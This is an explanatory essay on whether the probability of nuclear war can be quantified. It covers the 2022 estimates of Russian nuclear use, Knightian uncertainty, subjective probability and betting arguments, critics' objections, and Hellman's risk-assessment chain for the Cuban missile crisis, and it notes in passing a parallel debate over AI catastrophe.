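# Can the probability of nuclear war be quantified? The objection, the replies, and the same dispute over AI catastrophe

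## What a probability of nuclear war means, and what it means to call it unquantifiable

The probability of nuclear war is a number for how likely states are to use nuclear weapons against one another within a stated period. Academics, intelligence agencies and forecasting groups have published or produced such estimates, some for the use of a single weapon and some for an all-out exchange between the United States and Russia. They have almost no history to work from, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Some nuclear scholars conclude that a figure such as "1 percent a year" is meaningless, or at least misleading. Risk analysts and forecasters reply that judgment, past crises and the separate steps on the way to war can all support an estimate, and that governments make one anyway. Almost the same argument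 has since arisen over AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by artificial intelligence.

### The estimates of October 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Ukraine's army was winning back territory, Russia had just annexed four Ukrainian regions, and Vladimir Putin had said that the atomic bombing of Japan set a "precedent". Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor and former White House adviser, put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 10 to 20 percent and called that "intolerably high", in KALW's *How likely is a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine?* (2022). The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would use them in Ukraine within a year, and some analysts went as high as 25 percent. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, objected that nuclear strikes are too rare for any such figure to mean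 anything. Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery, in Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, called making such estimates a mistake.

The figures were less comparable than they looked. Bunn gave no time period. The Swift Centre, another group of forecasters, reported a chance of about 1.6 percent in UnHerd (2022), a tenth of Samotsvety's 16 percent, but its estimate covered only thirty days. Another estimate, 16.8 percent, was for a far larger event, a full nuclear war between Russia and the United States. It came from multiplying three guesses (30, 80 and 70 percent), and Brookings called it overly precise. So although 16 percent and 16.8 percent are nearly equal, the people who gave them had very different expectations.

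Putin did not use a nuclear weapon, but Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO official, told a conference in Dublin in July 2026 that she believed he had been prepared to, according to The Irish Times' *Putin was talked out of using nuclear weapon against Ukraine* (2026). Even if she is right, we can't tell from her account which forecaster did best, because the absence of a strike is compatible with a probability of 1.6 percent and with one of 25 percent. That leaves the question of what would make one of these numbers correct.

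### Frequencies, models and beliefs

Whether the probability of nuclear war can be quantified depends on what the number measures. A frequency probability is the share of many comparable trials in which an event happens. An insurer who gives a young driver a 6 percent chance of an accident this year has counted young drivers and their accidents, and more counting could show that the figure is wrong.

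Other probabilities come from a model that people have good reason to trust. A European roulette wheel has 37 equal pockets, so the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing in any given one. People can work that out without watching any spins, though a month of odd results would be a reason to doubt that the wheel is fair.

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something will happen, revised as evidence arrives. It is usually measured by the bets the person would accept. According to Samotsvety's forecast page, a real-money market on whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon offensively in 2022 was trading at 0.06. Someone who would pay at most six cents for a ticket worth a dollar if that happened assigns it a probability of 6 percent.

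All the October 2022 figures are of this last sort. There was no run of comparable wars to count, and no one had a model of Putin's decisions that they trusted as much as the odds on a roulette wheel. *What Are the Odds* (2013), a viewpoint in the *Nonproliferation Review*, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for nuclear war in general because there are so few data, and turns to Bayesian reasoning instead. A Bayesian starts with a degree of belief, expresses it as odds, and multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A belief of 5 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 19. A report that is twice as likely to appear if a strike is coming than if it is not moves the odds to 2 to 19, or nearly 10 percent. To move from 5 percent to even odds, the evidence would have to be nineteen times as likely if a strike is coming.

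In an interview with PBS, the journalist Bob Woodward agreed that American intelligence had raised its estimate of the chance of a Russian tactical nuclear strike from 5 percent to 10 and then to 50 by September 2022. But according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Woodward's book gives 50 percent as the chance of a strike if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. Some of the apparent rise may therefore have come from adding this condition rather than from a change in belief.

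### Knight and Keynes on what cannot be calculated

Critics of putting a number on the probability of nuclear war often appeal to a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant proportion of bottles to bursting, so he can treat the loss as a cost and pass it on to customers without knowing which bottles will burst. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has too few similar cases to calculate such a proportion. He has to form an estimate, and then estimate how far to trust it.

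Knight proposed the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the rest. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the odds from theory, as we can for a perfect die, or from past frequencies, as we can for house fires. Nuclear war looks like a clear example.

Knight's own account is less absolute than people make it. He thought that fire insurance and a unique judgment differed only in degree, since everything in experience resembles something else to some extent. One could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though he doubted that anybody would act on the count. One could also look at how well the same man had judged in all sorts of other situations, which Knight said people rely on constantly. Forecasters who cite their past accuracy are doing the same. He even allowed that a man who knows only that an urn holds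 red and black balls must bet as if the chances were equal. But he denied that any of this yields an objective probability that a judgment is correct, and wrote that to speak of one was "meaningless and fatally misleading". His text therefore supports critics who say that no objective figure for nuclear war is available, but gives much less support to those who say that people cannot form a probability judgment about it at all.

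In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) distinguished degrees of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of what he meant by uncertain begin with "the prospect of a European war", followed by the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. On these matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever."

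Europe had fought a great many wars, so Keynes cannot have been objecting that the record was too short, which is the usual complaint about nuclear war. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, traces Keynes's objection to his earlier work on probability. He held that the social world is organic, so that the relations between its parts change, and the laws that govern the whole need not be those that govern the parts. If so, a longer list of past wars would not have helped him much. Similarly, even if there had been a hundred more nuclear crises, under other leaders and with other weapons, we might still learn little from them about the next one.

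Keynes concedes, however, that the need to act compels practical people to behave exactly as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results. They do this by treating the present as a better guide to the future than it is, assuming that current opinion about the future is roughly correct, and copying everyone else. Keynes thought this approach was flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly.

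### The argument from betting

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and friend of Keynes, had already taken that concession much further. In 1926 he argued, in Dow's summary, that a person can always assign a subjective probability, even when no objective one is available. Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in 1954 built the idea into a general theory of rational choice.

Suppose one ticket pays £100 if any state uses a nuclear weapon in war within the year, and another pays £100 if none does. If someone will buy or sell the first at £4 and the second at £90, a trader can buy both from her for £94 and collect £100 whatever happens, leaving her with a certain loss of £6. Only prices that obey the rules of probability protect her against every such combination of trades, so if she prices the first ticket at £4, she must price the second at £96.

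Money bets on nuclear war work poorly because the winner may die before being paid. Savage's version does not depend on money. An interviewer can ask a person whether she would rather win a prize if the year passes without nuclear use or if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is white, then change the number of white balls until she has no preference. If she reaches that point with 96 white balls, she is acting as if the chance of nuclear use that year were 4 percent. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency conditions will always choose as though she held definite probabilities and was maximising expected benefit.

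Savage's argument does not show that anyone's probabilities are accurate. A person who puts nuclear war at 0.1 percent a year and one who puts it at 30 percent can both be consistent. The argument also needs a stronger premise than that people must act. Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London at about 0.02 percent over the following one to three months. Suppose a Londoner has forty years left to live, roughly 350,000 hours, and moving away would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours of life. If she stays, and cares only about hours of life, she acts as if her chance of dying in an attack were below 100 in 350,000, or about 0.03 percent. We can't tell from her choice whether she puts it at 0.02 percent or at zero. To get from that upper limit to a single number, Savage has to assume that she has a settled preference about every comparison anyone could put to her, including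 those she will never face.

The dispute is over that assumption. The same Londoner might buy the first ticket for £1, sell it only for £15, and decline to trade at any price in between, and no trader can lock in a profit against her. Dow treats unwillingness to settle on a probability as the mark of high uncertainty, and the theory that grew out of Ramsey's work does not allow for it. Daniel Ellsberg's later thought experiments with urns depend on a similar reluctance. The betting argument does succeed against anyone who claims to act with no view of the odds at all, but it assumes, without showing, that such a view must be a single figure.

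### What one percent a year implies

Many estimates take the form of an annual probability, the chance that the event happens within a given year. Such figures sound small, and it takes some arithmetic to see what they commit a person to. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − p. If p stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so that

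P(at least one war in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 percent a year, the chance of nuclear war is 55 percent over 80 years and 63 percent over a century, and it passes 50 percent in the 69th year. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance over a century is just under 10 percent. People who disagree about whether the annual chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent therefore also disagree about whether nuclear war is likely in the lifetime of a child born today.

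The result depends heavily on both assumptions, and constancy is plainly wrong in a crisis. In October 2022 Samotsvety put the chance of Russian nuclear use within a month at 5.3 percent. Held steady for a year, that risk would come to 48 percent, but the group's estimate for the year was 16 percent, so its members evidently expected the danger to fall soon. The Swift Centre's estimate of 1.6 percent for thirty days, held steady for a year, comes to about 18 percent, so the two groups may have disagreed much less about the year than about the month.

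The years are not independent if the forecaster is unsure of the annual rate. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent should also put the chance of war next year at 1 percent. But her figure for the century should be the average of 10 percent and 85 percent, or about 47 percent, well below the 63 percent that the simple formula gives. Each quiet decade would be evidence for the lower rate, which the formula doesn't take into account.

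The formula also helps answer people who say that nuclear war has no meaningful probability and that the chance is therefore 50/50. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends asking them several questions at once. At a constant rate, a 50 percent chance over one century means 0.7 percent a year and 75 percent over two centuries. Someone who answers 50/50 for both periods implies that the second century adds no risk, which is inconsistent with claiming to know nothing about the probability.

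### Four claims behind one word

"Unquantifiable" can stand for at least four claims, and an argument that defeats one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most radical claim is that nuclear war has no true probability, because nothing in the world corresponds to the figure in the way that the mix of balls in an urn corresponds to the chance of drawing a red one. De Finetti held that all probabilities, for coins as much as for wars, exist only in the mind of the person judging, and he still used them as a measure of belief. A critic who concludes from this claim that no number can be given therefore needs a further reason why a degree of belief is not worth stating.

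A second claim is that a true probability exists but nobody can know it. Peter Scoblic and David Mandel accepted this in a 2022 CNN article on the chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO, but still thought they could make an educated guess. They chose "highly unlikely", which NATO defines as 0 to 10 percent, and started from the midpoint. They treated ignorance of the true value as a reason to be modest about their estimate, while others treat it as a reason not to give one.

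Another view is that the probability can be estimated, but only within very wide bounds. Keynes wrote in 1921 that many probabilities that cannot be measured still lie between numerical limits, and that people can often rank one above another without measuring either. A range of 0.1 to 3 percent a year becomes 10 to 95 percent over a century, which covers most of the disagreement but rules out both "negligible" and "practically certain within ten years". Some who call the odds incalculable seem to mean only that the bounds are wide. Experts told Fortune (2022) that the odds of nuclear war were impossible to calculate, but they also gave a rough estimate with an upper limit when they said the likelihood was small so long as Western countries stayed out of direct fighting with Russia.

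The last claim is that even a reasonable estimate should not guide policy. An estimate that nuclear war from all causes has a 1 percent chance of happening each year does not help a government decide which of two ways of deploying its missiles is safer. People may also trust a published number more than its basis justifies, or use it mainly to frighten others into action. The betting argument does not answer this objection, because a critic can accept every step of it and still object. Answering it requires real cases in which having a number led someone to make a better decision than they would have made without one.

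## The case against putting a number on nuclear war

### One war, and no frequency

According to Brookings, Pavel Podvig objected to the October 2022 estimates on the grounds that nobody can calculate a frequency for events this rare, so there is nothing to turn into a probability. In *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?* (2024), the political scientist Janice Stein generalized this objection, arguing that no estimate of likelihood is valid without enough cases to generate a probability distribution.

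The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are even weaker evidence for estimating a probability than a count of two suggests. They came three days apart, in one war, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States also dropped the bombs deliberately, whereas much of the present worry is about a conventional war that turns nuclear because leaders misjudge each other. Stein points out that this has never happened. The 1945 bombings are a fair precedent for one scenario, but a single precedent doesn't give a frequency. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist quoted in Bove's *How likely is it that Putin will unleash a nuclear war?* (2022), said that a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city to force an end to the war would be pretty much what the United States did in 1945.

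Researchers have tried to learn more from the historical record by comparing pairs of states. Steward, in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2017 paper from the US Air War College, reviews two attempts, including one by Robert Rauchhaus, who treated each pair of states in each year as one observation. Rauchhaus concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that a pair without nuclear weapons was between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as a pair in which both had them. Steward finds this unconvincing, partly because of a known statistical problem. If an event never occurs in one group, the best-fitting estimate of its probability there is zero, so the ratio of the other group's probability to that estimate has no finite value.

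Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used a method that handles this problem, and their range was 0.09 to 30 times as likely. It narrowed to between 0.08 and 3 if they counted the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan as a war, a classification that depended on about a hundred battlefield deaths. With ranges this wide, we can't tell whether nuclear weapons make war more or less likely. And the studies counted wars between nuclear-armed states, not uses of nuclear weapons.

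Steward finds only three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War in 1973 and Kargil. If each had a 20 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three without one was 51 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was 97 percent. Avoiding nuclear war all three times is therefore evidence for the lower figure, but by less than two to one.

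In *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, Podvig (2022) still assessed the danger as an outsider, judging it by the steps that Russia had not yet taken. No Russian official had suggested that Ukraine could be a target. Russia kept its tactical warheads in storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and Western intelligence agencies, which watch the storage sites closely, had reported no sign of deployment. Only the final step, Putin's decision, was likely to escape detection. Podvig concluded that the world was still several steps away from nuclear use.

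This is a forecast without a number. Stein does something similar. She says that nobody can estimate the likelihood of escalation, but she also argues that Russia had no compelling reason to use even one tactical weapon, and that leaders gamble much more readily to avoid a defeat than when they are winning. As Podvig and Stein apply it, the objection from frequency rules out figures but still lets people say that one situation is more dangerous than another. Podvig's method also depends on information that he may not have had. Stein mentions unconfirmed reports that Russia moved some tactical weapons out of storage that autumn, and if they are right, Russia had already taken one of his steps.

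### Nobody to settle the argument

Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery agree with Podvig about frequencies. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had answered Podvig by recommending Bayesian estimates instead. Nelson and Montgomery say that Bayesian reasoning can help a person revise her own estimate but provides no way to decide between it and anyone else's. They cite the odds that President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy gave for the Cuban missile crisis, which differed by a factor of more than thirty. They don't think a team of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on settled questions, could solve the problem either, because such teams rely on good base rates.

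Critics argue that rank and experience don't help either, quoting what the RAND economist Alain Enthoven once told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The retort applies equally to economists and forecasters. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about nuclear war.

Observation would settle such a disagreement very slowly. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. A year without nuclear war has a 99.9 percent chance under the first estimate and a 99 percent chance under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of about 1.009. It would take 77 such years, nearly the whole nuclear age so far, to favour the first estimate by two to one.

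Peter Scoblic, who once worked on arms control for the US Senate, ran into the same difficulty when he reviewed Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast for London on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments on his review, two of the forecasters listed four ways a nuclear conflict might go: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to places such as London. They said that someone who knew nothing more should give each a 25 percent chance. Scoblic asked why they should not split containment in Ukraine into containment on one battlefield, in one region and in the whole country. That would make six outcomes and lower the chance of escalation to London to 17 percent without any new information.

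Besides appealing to ignorance, the forecasters argued that fear of a British strike on Moscow would hold Russia back. But someone who gives that fear less weight will estimate a higher probability, and there is no agreed starting point from which to correct either estimate.

Nelson went further in Newsweek's *How can we predict a nuclear war*, saying that such calculations "just aren't meaningful". That does not follow from our inability to tell which estimate is right. If one surgeon tells a patient that she has a 10 percent chance of surviving a new operation, and another says 40 percent, she can't tell who is right. She has still learned that neither expects her to live, which is worth knowing if their experience with other operations carries over. So the question is whether we can learn anything about nuclear war from past crises, conventional wars and equipment failures, and the argument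 about adjudication does not settle that.

Nelson and Montgomery allow analysts to make relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", but they write that nobody in the Kremlin is turning a dial that changes the probability of nuclear use. If no quantity rises or falls, it is hard to see what "more than yesterday" compares.

### Leaders who bargain with the danger

Analysts of nuclear war, unlike seismologists, have to allow for deception, because the leaders who would start such a war care how likely other people think it is and try to influence those estimates.

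Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped American ideas about deterrence, explained how a leader can use the risk of war as a threat. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe if the war would destroy the country making the threat. A threat to do something that might lead to war is easier to believe. The country could put its forces on alert, for example, or send troops into a disputed area, where an accident or a frightened officer could start a war. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". McDermott, writing on the psychology of such crises, discusses three ways leaders can use chance as leverage: through accidents, doubts about their own self-control, and the actions of people they do not control.

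Suppose the opponent would lose s by giving way and L in a nuclear war, and believes that standing firm carries a probability r of war. He does better to give way if

r × L > s

If nuclear war would be fifty times as bad for a leader's opponent as giving way, the opponent will give way once he thinks standing firm carries more than a 2 percent risk of war. A leader who can raise that estimate from 1 percent to 3 percent therefore gets what he wants, even if the real danger hasn't changed.

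Nelson and Montgomery infer that estimates based on public behaviour will tend to be too high, because the Kremlin gains leverage by making threats in public, while efforts to calm a crisis often work better in private. They compare the effect to a ratchet, since each new threat raises the estimate, even if it is identical to the last one, and outsiders see little that would lower it.

In Bayesian terms, the mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability that a leader will use a nuclear weapon, and thinks a leader who will use one is 1.5 times as likely to make a threat as one who won't. One threat should raise her estimate to about 7 percent. If she treats four threats as independent pieces of evidence, she reaches 21 percent. But a leader who has found one threat useful will probably repeat it whether or not he means it, so the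 second, third and fourth threats should barely change her estimate.

An analyst who sees this can correct for it, and Western governments seem to have done so. According to Stein, they judged Putin's threats by their context and kept sending Ukraine more advanced weapons. They took the threats seriously only once, in the autumn of 2022, when his army was in retreat.

That episode also counts against the idea that hidden facts mostly point towards safety. In Stein's account, Washington was alarmed by secret evidence. American intelligence had overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and there were the reports of weapons leaving storage. Around the same time General Mark Milley, the top American officer, spoke at length by telephone with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, about Russia's nuclear doctrine, and each reassured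 the other. So outsiders lacked some evidence that should have raised their estimates and some that should have lowered them. That is a good reason for them to hold their estimates less firmly, but it doesn't show that the estimates were too high.

Forecasters can also reply that they can estimate what a leader will do even though he is free to choose. They can make the estimate conditional on a policy. Scoblic suggests asking how likely nuclear war would be if NATO imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Samotsvety gave a similar conditional estimate in October 2022, a 2.5 percent chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a month of a first nuclear strike there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) presents forecasting as a way to understand and manage escalation.

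The estimate can include bluffing too. Suppose an official deciding whether to send Ukraine longer-range missiles thinks there is a 95 percent chance that Putin's threats over the missiles are empty. If they are not, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he would carry them out. On her estimates, sending the missiles adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of nuclear use.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that a choice cannot have a probability.

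Poker players can estimate each other's bluffs because they see many hands. The official has to base her 95 percent on Putin's record of empty threats, and he made most of those when his army was not in retreat, so she has only one case like the present one. Stein adds that Putin's reputation as a bluffer encourages NATO to ignore him, though one day he may not be bluffing. A published estimate could also affect the bargaining. If voters in NATO countries read that the missiles add 10 points to the risk, Putin has more reason to keep threatening.

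### Secrecy and luck

In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, Pelopidas and Egeland (2024) object to more than published percentages. They argue against a diplomatic programme in which states with and without nuclear weapons set aside their dispute over disarmament and work together to identify and block the most likely routes to nuclear use. They say this programme requires knowledge nobody can obtain, encourages overconfidence and gives no meaningful guidance on policy.

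The first complaint draws on theories of accidents. In a "normal" accident, small failures in a complicated system combine in a way nobody foresaw. In an "epistemic" accident, a belief the designers had good reason to hold turns out to be false. An analyst who adds up the known routes to nuclear war will miss both kinds.

Secrecy makes the risk even harder to estimate. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, notes that the US government guards its nuclear secrets and that Soviet archives are hard to get into, so historians are still revising their accounts of the Cuban missile crisis. Steward writes that when Kennedy's top military advisers urged him to invade Cuba, the Soviet Union probably already had tactical nuclear weapons there, ready for use against an American attack. Washington did not know this, so any American estimate of the risk of invading would have left out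 perhaps the most important fact.

Opening the archives would not solve the whole problem if luck played a large part. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, defines "nuclear luck", which he says political and military leaders have long acknowledged and scholars have failed to account for. He treats it as part of the larger problem of limited control and knowledge. A crisis may end peacefully because of something nobody was managing, in which case it is a mistake to credit the people in charge. Hatfield's *Luck in war* quotes two US defence secretaries who disagreed about the role of luck. Robert McNamara, who held the post during the Cuban crisis, said that both sides had "absolutely lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld denied that luck had won the Cold War and credited resolve and courage.

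Pelopidas also holds that two "unknowables" define the nuclear realm. Unlike a secret, an unknowable is something no document could reveal. Scoblic's 2023 report raises questions that seem unknowable in this sense: how much of the peace between the superpowers was due to good strategy rather than luck, and how a nuclear war would unfold.

Pelopidas accuses existing scholarship of a "survivability bias". Every crisis that historians can study ended without nuclear war, so they may credit the leaders' methods for outcomes that were partly due to luck.

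There is a tension here, because calling an escape lucky usually means that the worse outcome had a substantial chance of happening. If the chance of war over Cuba had been one in a million, McNamara would have had no reason to talk about luck. The same tension appears when Pelopidas and Egeland, summarising their article in OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, say that leading figures of the risk-reduction school have systematically underestimated the chances of disaster. This assumes that the chances were higher than the estimates. They could answer that their point is about control, since a passenger can know that the brakes have failed without knowing the odds of a crash. That is fair, but claiming that the chances were underestimated still requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

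Pelopidas had already warned in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Scoblic supplies some evidence that experts are prone to overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that events political experts had called certain happened only 80 percent of the time. But Tetlock could measure this only because the experts had given probabilities. An expert who says that deterrence is "robust" may be just as overconfident, but that is much harder to show.

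The complaint about guidance is more persuasive. Pelopidas and Egeland observe that people have used the language of risk reduction to argue for deep cuts in nuclear stockpiles, for new nuclear weapons and for a return to explosive testing. They add that deterrence depends on threats that leave something to chance, particularly when a state promises to defend its allies, so a government that relies on it can't try to eliminate the risk.

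Missile defence shows how the same aim can support opposite policies. In Steward's account, the strategist Herman Kahn wanted the United States to build defences because a country that could defeat an attack would, he reasoned, be a less attractive target. Schelling thought that building them might provoke an attack, because a rival that saw its chance to strike disappearing could strike first. They disagreed about whether defences would raise or lower the probability of an attack, and they had no measurement that could settle it.

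However, Pelopidas and Egeland accept that some measures, such as electronic locks on warheads, may reduce risk "in an objective sense". They deny only that anyone can derive such measures from risk analysis. This seems too strong for locks, which make unauthorised use less likely and have little obvious tendency to raise the risk. An analyst can therefore recommend them without knowing the overall probability of war. Pelopidas and Egeland's argument works best against estimates for measures such as missile defence, which may both raise and lower the risk, because the analyst then needs to know the size of each effect.

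### Nuclear death in micromorts

Scoblic objected partly to the units used for Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast. The group estimated that someone who stayed in London had a 0.00241 percent chance of dying in a nuclear attack in the next month. That is 24 micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Scoblic accepts that such units help people compare dangers, decide whether to leave a city and direct charitable money. But he says counting nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours of productivity "trivializes the apocalypse" by equating it with the time lost to a short daily nap.

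For a million people, 24 micromorts comes to 24 expected deaths a month. If 24 people died separately each month, the city would carry on. But the group's figures describe a chance of about 1 in 8,300 each month that a nuclear weapon hits London, which would kill most people in the centre and destroy many hospitals and public services. The average doesn't show this difference. Scoblic makes a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. Adding up the victims' lost productivity would leave out how far the attacks changed American society and politics.

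He also worries that if officials are told the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month is 0.067 percent, they might decide that they can safely ignore it. He is not against numbers, and gave a forecast of his own. He also put a 95 percent probability on his prediction that policymakers would not take forecasts seriously if they came in such clinical terms. He asks people who calculate the risk to try to imagine the war as well.

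Nelson and Montgomery worry about the opposite, that analysts inflate their estimates to create urgency. Both worries could be justified, since "20 percent" frightens people in a way that "24 in a million" does not. But neither article gives an example of an official acting differently after seeing such a figure. And Scoblic's complaint would be much weaker if forecasters reported the chance of an attack and the likely number of deaths separately.

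### What the critics want

The critics favor different policies, and they do not all mean the same thing when they call nuclear war unquantifiable. Podvig wanted Western governments to say openly that they would never endanger Russia's existence, and politicians, experts and the press to make it unacceptable even to think of using nuclear weapons. He objects to calculating probabilities from frequencies, which does not rule out his own judgment of the danger.

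Nelson and Montgomery favour arms control's approach of closing off paths to war, starting by reducing anything Putin might gain from a limited strike. They recommend planning for what is possible without assigning probabilities. They waver on what "unquantifiable" means. When they deny that anyone is turning a dial, they seem to say that there is no objective probability, but they also refer to "the actual probability of Putin deciding to use a nuclear weapon", which suggests that one exists but nobody can find it.

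Pelopidas and Egeland want to advance disarmament, and they advise its supporters to argue from explicit moral commitments or a general ethic of restraint. They say that the risk cannot be measured and that talk of risk is a poor guide to policy. The second claim could be true even if someone found a way to measure the risk.

Steward accepts deterrence but does not trust it to last. He believes that nuclear war has a true probability, that nobody knows it, and that the Cuban crisis showed it was "not small enough". He therefore thinks one can set a loose lower bound on it, a much milder position than Stein's. Scoblic's position is milder still, though he quotes James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years and calls himself a believer in probabilistic forecasting. Acton says he cannot estimate the probability of nuclear use even to the nearest order of magnitude.

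Tom Vaughan, a researcher on nuclear politics, told Newsweek that any probability people assign to general nuclear war is too high to be acceptable. That would settle the matter if some policy carried no risk, but Nye (2022), in *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, doubts that one does. He asks whether the United States could still deter Russia in Europe if it gave up its own arsenal, and argues that lowering the chance of an all-out catastrophe means learning to live with some risk. A government choosing between Nye's approach and abolition has to judge which makes nuclear war less likely, even if it never writes down a figure.

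Declining to give a figure does not make it any easier to judge which policy to follow. Steward starts from the premise that nobody knows the risk and criticises leaders who leave their country undefended against incoming missiles. Pelopidas and Egeland start from much the same premise but argue for restraint and disarmament. If risk analysis is a poor guide because people can use it to support almost any policy, so is the claim that the risk is unknowable.

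## The case for putting a number on nuclear war

The Bayesian estimates that Seth Baum recommended in reply to Podvig do not depend on a frequency. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses baseball to explain how a probability can differ from a past frequency. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice since it began in 1903, a frequency of about 1.8 percent a year, but bookmakers gave them a 17 percent chance of winning in 2018 because they had a good team that year.

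Baum has answered Podvig if Podvig meant that a rare event cannot have a probability. A forecaster in October 2022 could have used Podvig's evidence and added a number. But bookmakers see the players in many games and find out every autumn who won, and forecasters of nuclear war have neither advantage. Baum shows that an estimate can mean something, but not that it will be any good. To make good estimates, risk analysts need evidence, and they have looked for it the way engineers study accidents.

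### Estimating a disaster before the first one

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of a failure that has never happened. Using probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of smaller failures that could end in disaster and estimate the probability of each step, given the one before. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), analysts formalised the method in the 1970s for nuclear reactors, and by 1985 others had built a similar model of the command and control of American nuclear forces. Designers of American warheads must also ensure that, if a warhead's explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million.

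Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, wants to apply the method to nuclear deterrence as a whole. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains it with the crash of a Concorde in July 2000. A tyre struck debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. This was the airliner's first fatal accident, so its record until that day gave a crash rate of zero.

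Counts already existed for the first two steps, however. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, takes them from the accident investigation. In 83,941 flight cycles there were 57 tyre failures, six of which penetrated a fuel tank, or about one punctured tank in 14,000 flights. An analyst could have used figures from other jets for fires and crashes. If one punctured tank in ten caught fire and half of the fires were fatal, a Concorde would crash about once in 280,000 flights. Someone who doubted both fractions could still have seen that the tyres needed attention.

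### Hellman's chain for Cuba

Hellman published his first estimate of the risk of nuclear war in 2008. To keep the work manageable, he considered only wars that began with a crisis over Cuba. He explains the calculation in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. It starts with three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off such a crisis. The United States put missiles in Turkey, which led to the crisis of 1962. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to restore the naval blockade of Cuba. In the 2000s the United States planned missile defences in eastern Europe, and Russia responded in 2008 with talk of basing bombers in Cuba.

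| Step | Hellman's estimate | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 in 50 years | 6% a year |
| The event becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% a year |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10–50% | 0.2–1% a year |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% a year |

Over a 78-year life, the third line gives a chance of nuclear use of roughly 15 to 50 percent.

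Together, the first two steps estimate only how often crises occur. Hellman counted three triggers in fifty years, one of which became a crisis, but ten triggers and one crisis would have given the same rate of one crisis in fifty years. He has since merged the two steps, arguing that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He allows that 1 or 4 percent a year would be as defensible as 2, but a single crisis is compatible with a wider range. If the true rate were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one crisis in fifty years would be 22 percent, and if it were 6 percent, the chance of no more than one would be 19 percent.

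Most of the dispute is about the third step. There are no counts for it, so Hellman relied on the judgments of people who had managed the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, and McNamara feared he would not live out the week. Bundy put the risk at about 1 percent, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's judgments because they did not know about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, or that Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes.

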